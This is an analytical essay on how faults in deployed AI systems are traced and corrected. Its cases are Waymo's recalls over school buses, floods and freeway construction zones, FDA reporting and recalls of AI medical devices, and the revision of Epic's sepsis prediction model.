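Waymo explained the cause of the school bus incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path, although the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

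This can happen without any fault in the older feature. Suppose, for example, that the car moves out of the way if it estimates a chance of more than 50% that it is blocking a bus. The old prediction method predicts that a stopped bus will stay where it is, so the estimate is 30% and the car waits. The new method gives more weight to the fact that buses soon set off again, which may make it more accurate in ordinary traffic. The estimate rises to 60%, and the car drives past the children. An engineer who tested the prediction method and the older feature separately might find nothing wrong with either.

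The August release introduced this regression. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and it installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the correction, the car would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to attribute any later improvement to this one correction.

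On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall report, dated 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It told Reuters that it was filing the recall because high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

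The recall put Waymo's explanation on the public record, along with a date after which the fault should have disappeared. It changed nothing in the cars, since they all already had the new software.

### The incidents after the fix

Austin's school district disputed almost immediately that the repair had worked. In a memo quoted by Electrek, the district counted five violations after the November update and wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's view that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations.

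Those five violations are weak evidence that the update failed. Waymo told the district on 5 November that the new software was in place, but installation only began that day, and some cars ran the old version for up to 12 more days. To tell whether the update failed in those five cases, we would need to know which version each car was running.

The district had documented 19 violations by late November and 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). Four more violations in about two months, a period that included the winter holidays, suggest that violations had become less frequent but had not stopped.

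NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a self-driving car passing a stopped school bus in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

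This doesn't look like the fault Waymo described in December, in which the car determined on its own that it was blocking another vehicle. Here it stopped, sent a sensible query and acted on a wrong answer. The remedy was to keep the car stopped for a bus with active signals, which does not help if someone has just told the car that the signals are inactive.

The first cause might still have contributed. The software may already have classified the car as being in the way, and the car might have moved even if the answer had been "Yes". Engineers could test this by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator, once with the answer changed to "Yes" and once with the feature for priority vehicles turned off. If the car stayed still in the first replay, the wrong answer was necessary for the error. If it also stayed still in the second, the older feature had contributed too.

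There are other signs of more than one cause. An Austin transport official told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars did not stop before approaching a bus, whereas the recall covered cars that were stopped or stopping. Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights, according to a company statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. This suggests its engineers were also concerned about how well the car recognised the signals. Finally, Waymo found the August fault while looking into "increased rates" of passing school buses, so there may have been earlier cases that the August release cannot explain.

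I think it is likely that the later incidents have several causes, and that the November update corrected only one of them. Waymo's explanation in the recall report could be right about the incidents its engineers had studied and still not cover the rest.

### The recall query

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date when Waymo said every car had the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents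 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The cars could have improved even if most of the incidents came after the remedy. The faulty release had been widely used for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, whereas almost a year passed between the remedy and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 36 or so school weeks that followed. Then 60% came after the remedy, but the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.8. If all 30 happened in the first 12 school weeks, however, the rate during those weeks was 2.5 a week, slightly higher than before the remedy.

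Waymo's reply makes the second pattern more plausible. The company told reporters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If citations are a fair guide to incidents, most of the later incidents happened between mid-November and March. That would mean the November remedy left much of the problem in place, and some later change explains the months without citations.

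Citations are only a rough measure of violations, though. The first known incident in the recall report did not lead to one. A district without cameras on its buses will miss most violations. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of the time since March.

NHTSA requested the number of encounters with stopped buses, which would be much more informative. If the cars used to pass one stopped bus in 500, showing with 95% confidence that their rate had fallen below that level would require about 1,500 encounters without an error. A single new violation would raise the requirement to about 2,400.

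Counting encounters would also allow a fair comparison with human drivers. They are not a demanding standard here, since Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a robotaxi fleet can drive better than the average person and still have a fault that recurs whenever the same situation does. Koopman, a critic of Waymo's handling of the case, objects that the problem had occurred dozens of times despite at least two attempts to fix it.

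### A car that detected the flood and drove on

The school bus case began with an update, and Waymo responded by issuing another update. In the flood case, Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive.

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. A car could lose control in such water. The report covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness was probably long-standing rather than introduced by a recent update.

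The car detected the hazard but continued, so a better detector of unfamiliar scenes would not have solved this problem. Waymo does not say why the car continued, and it left the report's field for the cause empty. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, or it may have treated stopping on a fast road as the greater risk. The first fault would require a change to how the car estimates depth, and the second a change to how it compares the two risks.

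Waymo could reduce the risk without knowing the answer. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the system's operating scope, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions were quick to apply and did not depend on how the car responded to floodwater. However, they work only where someone can predict the flood, so a burst water main on a dry day would not trigger the weather controls.

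NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it. Waymo could have made a similar restriction for school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and was still asking in January.

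### Closed freeway lanes

The separate recall over freeway construction zones covers 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in its amended version of 2 July, describes two groups of incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

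Waymo gives two causes, either or both of which could apply. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and they sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus fault because in both cases a reasonable aim, avoiding another hazard or not blocking a bus, outweighed a more important rule.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates Waymo's first report to 12 June. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified the regulators itself. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to the freeways on 25 June. Every car had the update by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones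 better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one.

The problem then returned. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, based on Waymo's next recall notice, that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The table shows what followed each attempted fix.

| Attempt | Date | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|
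| Temporary freeway limits, then better information about closures | From 20 April | Seven cars on 18 May |
| New software for construction zones | 16–29 June | Eight cars from 1 October to 6 November |
| Update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 6 November | Three cars on 9 November |

The later incidents may have had different causes from the earlier ones. For example, the cars in Phoenix missed signs on a ramp, while those near San Francisco drove between cones. But after each attempted fix, the cars could still enter a closed lane in some other way, or in the same way under slightly different conditions.

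Several of the incidents also came in groups, with five cars involved on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one will probably mislead the next. Seven incidents in one day may therefore reveal only one weakness. A fleet can also repeat an error many times before anyone works out the cause, which is a good reason to restrict driving first.

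California eventually banned Waymo from the state's freeways because of the repeated incursions, which its Department of Motor Vehicles called an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents since October.

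Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed another recall at the same time because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand. For this recall, Waymo had installed new software before it filed, as it had for the school buses.

### How engineers found the causes

The public account of the school bus fault relies mainly on monitoring and release history. Waymo noticed that violations had become more frequent, studied the incidents and traced the behaviour to the August release. This is good evidence that the release contributed to the fault, because the feature for priority vehicles already existed before it and had not caused the behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo had run the old and new software on the same recordings and published how often each version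 drove on. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the correction but gives no method or numbers.

The public evidence about the flood consists of a single incident and the car's own record that it had detected water. The error was therefore not a failure to detect the water, but this evidence doesn't explain why the car decided to continue. For the construction zones, the two causes are joined by "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it and drove in anyway.

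Waymo does not credit a heatmap, a sparse autoencoder or any other interpretability tool in its recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. It explains the errors using quantities that its software already produces and engineers can name, such as a predicted movement or a detected hazard. Waymo may have used interpretability tools internally or described them in confidential answers to NHTSA.

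Such tools could help most with what these records don't show. If a car drives past a bus whose lights it should have detected, engineers could erase the lights from the recording and check whether the planned path changes. They could also look for an internal feature that responds to flashing red lights and check which light patterns fail to activate it. For the flood, they would need to see how the software weighed stopping against continuing. Researchers have done this with planners that score each candidate path separately for collisions, progress and traffic rules. A heatmap over the water would show only that the car had responded to it, which Waymo already knew.

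## What happens after a medical AI makes an error?

When a medical AI misses a tumour, the patient goes home with a normal report, and the error may go unnoticed until the disease has progressed. Errors in transport can be easier to detect, such as when a school bus camera records a robotaxi driving past. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much scan-reading software as medical devices. It relies mainly on manufacturers and hospitals to report errors, but its rules often don't require them to report a single wrong reading.

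### From the clinic to the regulator

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the American reporting system. An error typically reaches the FDA in four steps:

1. A doctor, technician or patient notices a problem and tells the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer investigates. It must report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals and importers also have to report certain events.
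3. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.
4. The report goes into a public database called MAUDE, where FDA staff and outside researchers can look for patterns.

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date. In 73%, there was no record of whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general.

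The manufacturer's investigation matters most, because outsiders can rarely examine the software. In a 2019 case, a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed the result was wrong. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to how data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

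A rise in reports is hard to interpret. In 2021, Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before that, and has received at least 100 since. The reports don't show how many operations used the system, so nobody can tell from them whether it became more dangerous. Two patients who had strokes are suing, while TruDi's current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

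*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. It found that the AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, and that 148 reports contained too little information to tell. The FDA also has fewer specialists to follow up such cases. Reuters reported that an FDA unit that tested devices by trying to "break" their models lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025.

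### Why a wrong reading may leave no trace

Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues use this example to show why one patient's outcome is not enough to show that the model malfunctioned. Even if the model were perfectly accurate, one in five patients given an 80% chance would be healthy.

The fault appears only across a group of patients. If a model gives each of 100 people an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, its probabilities are clearly wrong. Even ten people could be enough to show this, since seven of them would be healthy at the same rate. If the 80% estimates were accurate, seven or more people would be healthy in fewer than one in 1,000 such groups. But if the ten went to ten different hospitals, each hospital would see at most one false alarm and would have nothing to report.

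Doctors may also have no reason to report an error they have noticed. A radiologist can overrule a false alarm and move on to the next scan. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may simply ignore a model they find unhelpful, and that this doesn't count as a malfunction. If the radiologist and the model both miss a tumour, a later scan may reveal it, but somebody would still have to check what the software had shown on the earlier one.

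The reports that arrive probably overrepresent faults that are easy to see. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 safety events, of which 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. These percentages cover only problems that people noticed, so they don't show how often algorithms are wrong.

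Problems with how people used the AI were more prominent in the events that harmed patients. These problems can happen even when the software works as designed. For example, some products move brain scans with a suspected blocked artery to the front of the radiologist's queue. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* reports an FDA warning that doctors may not realise these products only set priorities. A doctor who takes the absence of an alert as proof that the artery is clear could miss a stroke.

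### What a report would need to contain

NHTSA asked Waymo for software versions, video and planned paths so that it could work out why each car had driven past a school bus. To find the cause of a wrong diagnosis, engineers would need comparable records:

- the software version and the exact image it received
- the model's score, the threshold for reporting a finding, and what the doctor saw on the screen
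- the doctor's opinion before and after seeing the result
- the confirmed diagnosis and how doctors established it
- the number of similar patients the model had read, and how many of those readings were wrong.

With the image and software version, engineers could repeat the error and test explanations for it, for instance by erasing a chest drain from the image. The model's score would also help them find the cause. If a missed tumour scored 0.29 against a threshold of 0.30, the threshold may be too high, whereas a score of 0.01 would mean the model barely responded to the tumour. The doctor's earlier opinion would show whether the model's output had led the doctor to abandon a correct answer.

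A report about one patient cannot provide the last item on the list. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have changed the training data or the conditions of use. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients receive similar results and compare accuracy between groups. These updates could reveal a distribution shift before anyone links it to an injury, but manufacturers would need confirmed diagnoses to measure accuracy.

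### How often companies recall AI devices

Some errors lead to a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices had been recalled. Two other studies focused on the reasons for recalls: *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025).

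| Study | Devices studied | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not counted |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not stated | 162 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |

The teams used different device lists and end dates, which may explain why the shares differ slightly. The number of recalls depends on the counting method. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one recall covering five scanner models would count five times.

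Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of these pairings came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Most AI devices take this route, known as 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 43% is consistent with the median of 458 days, which implies that fewer than half of the recalled devices had a recall in their first year. The risk for a typical AI device is much lower. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

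Both teams suspected that weak clinical evidence leads to recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those missing this information. But products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. A company can recall a scanner because of a faulty lock, which a clinical study of the scanner's AI would not have prevented.

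Ren and colleagues therefore adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. Their main finding is that devices with missing information were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study (the hazard ratio). The interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. They counted a result as evidence if the probability of an effect in that direction was at least 80%, which allows up to a one-in-five chance that the association runs the other way. They applied this standard to more than 30 variables.

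Lee and colleagues report a stronger result. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7. They adjusted for medical specialty, year and type of company, but not for whether the device included hardware, so part of their result may reflect faults in scanners. Recalls seem more common among devices with little published evidence, but it is much less certain that better clinical studies would have prevented them.

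### How many recalls concern the model's judgement?

The published categories don't separate a model's wrong judgement from an ordinary software fault. Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recalls as "diagnostic or measurement errors", but this category describes the consequence of a fault rather than its cause. Software that flips an image from left to right can cause a wrong diagnosis even if the AI reads the image correctly.

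Chen and colleagues used the root causes recorded by the FDA. Software design accounted for 68 of 162 recalls (42%), software changes for only seven, and companies were still investigating another 37 (23%). "Software design" could cover both a model that learned a shortcut and a program that crashes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the database lacks detail about such faults.

Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of 113 recalls to software and give a short example for each of the 40 recalled devices. The examples include scanners that would not start promptly, lost data, and software that could bring up another patient's scan. Only one example, a product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment, clearly concerns the model's judgement. Two more might, because they mention incorrect measurements or estimates. This is a rough count, since the descriptions are only a few words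 long and one device had 27 recalls. Even so, recalls for ordinary faults seem far more common than recalls for bad judgement.

Ren and colleagues searched complaint reports and European safety notices, and found a problem with use for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, a software problem for 11 and a problem with the output for 10. They conclude that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but their data don't establish this, because they recorded only whether a device had ever had such a problem, not whether the problem caused the recall or came before it.

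The small number of recalls for bad judgement could mean that authorised models seldom make serious mistakes. It could also mean that manufacturers seldom learn of serious mistakes, or that they correct them without a recall. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would omit any correction a company made by retraining a faulty model in such an update.

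### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Errors and revisions are better documented publicly for a widely used model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is sold by Epic, which makes electronic patient records. Its developers fitted the first version to data from three health systems, according to *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019). The model added up weighted values for vital signs, laboratory results, medications, procedures and other information, with the same weights in every hospital.

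In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of hospitals were using. Across nearly 40,000 hospital stays, the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). No report about a single patient could have revealed this weakness, because even a good model misses some cases.

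Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers explains in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and a warning system has to learn what patients look like before that point.

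The model may also have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If a doctor orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis, the order predicts the diagnosis well but gives the doctor no new information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes a test of this possibility. The first version of the model had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

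An invented example shows how the overall figure could be higher than the figure for patients not yet treated. Suppose doctors have already started treating 35 of 100 patients with sepsis. The model ranks these 35 above a random patient without sepsis 90% of the time, but the other 65 only 47% of the time. The overall AUROC is 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.47, or about 0.62. The model looks modestly useful, although it doesn't help identify the patients whose doctors have not yet noticed the sepsis.

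### What the redesign changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes three changes. Epic replaced the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. It trained the model to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. The model now also trains on each hospital's own data, which should reduce the effect of differences between hospitals.

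The new definition and local training address known weaknesses of the first version. But the second version still receives information about medications and procedures, so its predictions could in principle still depend on doctors' suspicions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in tests on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* reports a range of 0.80 to 0.90 for only the predictions made before a sign that doctors had recognised the illness. The small drop is good evidence that the second version depends much less on doctors' suspicions.

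The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because these studies tested the two versions on different patients and used different signs of recognition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that even the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across studies. Some of that range may depend on whether researchers evaluated the model by patient or by prediction. The model makes many predictions during a stay, and many researchers judge it only by the highest one. The published comparisons also don't show how many patients the first version would have flagged and the second would miss.

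A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If 100 of 2,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 80 of them along with 15% of the other 1,900, it raises 365 alarms, of which 285 are false. Researchers who tested the second version found that most of its alarms would be hard to rely on, because it raised many alerts, only a small share were correct, and results varied greatly between health systems. They recommend that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

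Local training makes such tests more important because each hospital then has a different model. A good result in one hospital is weaker evidence about another than if both used the same weights. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya in 2026 that the company already advises its customers to validate and customise such models locally.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A company that changes an authorised device may need the FDA's permission again, which can delay a repair. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to get permission in advance. The company describes its planned changes, how it will develop, test and install them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

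Take an invented company whose software detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan might contain the following:

- **Planned change:** retrain the model with images from new scanners. The disease, the patients and the form of the output stay the same.
- **Method:** test each update on 200 new X-rays that show a collapsed lung. After allowing for sampling error, the update must detect at least 85% of them. Of 1,000 older X-rays that the previous version read correctly, it may misread no more than ten.
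- **Impact:** retraining could make the model worse on older scanners. The test on older X-rays should detect this, and the company will keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

A year later, a hospital reports that the software is missing collapsed lungs on images from a new scanner. The company retrains the model, which now detects 184 of the 200 test cases (92%, with a 95% interval from 87% to 95%) and misreads six of the older X-rays. The update passes both tests, so the company can install it. If the update had misread 15 older X-rays, the company would have had to hold it back, even though it corrected the reported fault.

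Other errors would require repairs that the plan doesn't mention.

| Error | Repair | In this plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses collapsed lungs on a new scanner | Retrain with images from that scanner | Yes |
| Misses them in patients without a chest drain | Retrain with more untreated patients | No |
| Misses them when the patient is lying down | Add the patient's position as an input | No |
| Overlooks a disease it never learned | Add the disease to the output | No |

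The company can still make the last three repairs, but they fall under the ordinary rules, so the FDA may need to review them first. In the meantime, the company can advise hospitals not to rely on the software for the affected patients.

It could also have written a broader plan, such as retraining the model whenever its accuracy falls for a group of patients. That would have covered the patients without drains once somebody had identified them. But the broader the plan, the harder it is for the FDA to predict what the changes will do. A repair can also go well beyond routine retraining, as Epic's redesign did when it changed both the definition of the disease and the type of model.

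An update can also meet the plan's requirements without fixing the fault. If most of the 200 test patients already had a chest drain, a model that relied on drains would pass. Someone has to discover this shortcut before the company can choose test cases that expose it.

### Changes under European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a device, and national authorities publish them. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices in 18 European countries, covering 39 of the 903 devices in their study. If an independent certification body has approved a device, the manufacturer also needs that body's approval before making a change that could affect safety or performance.

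The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains a rule closer to the American plan. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, a change that the provider specified at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. This exemption would not cover a repair that nobody had thought of at that assessment. It is also not yet available in late 2026. The Act set August 2027 as the date when its high-risk rules would begin to apply to medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028.
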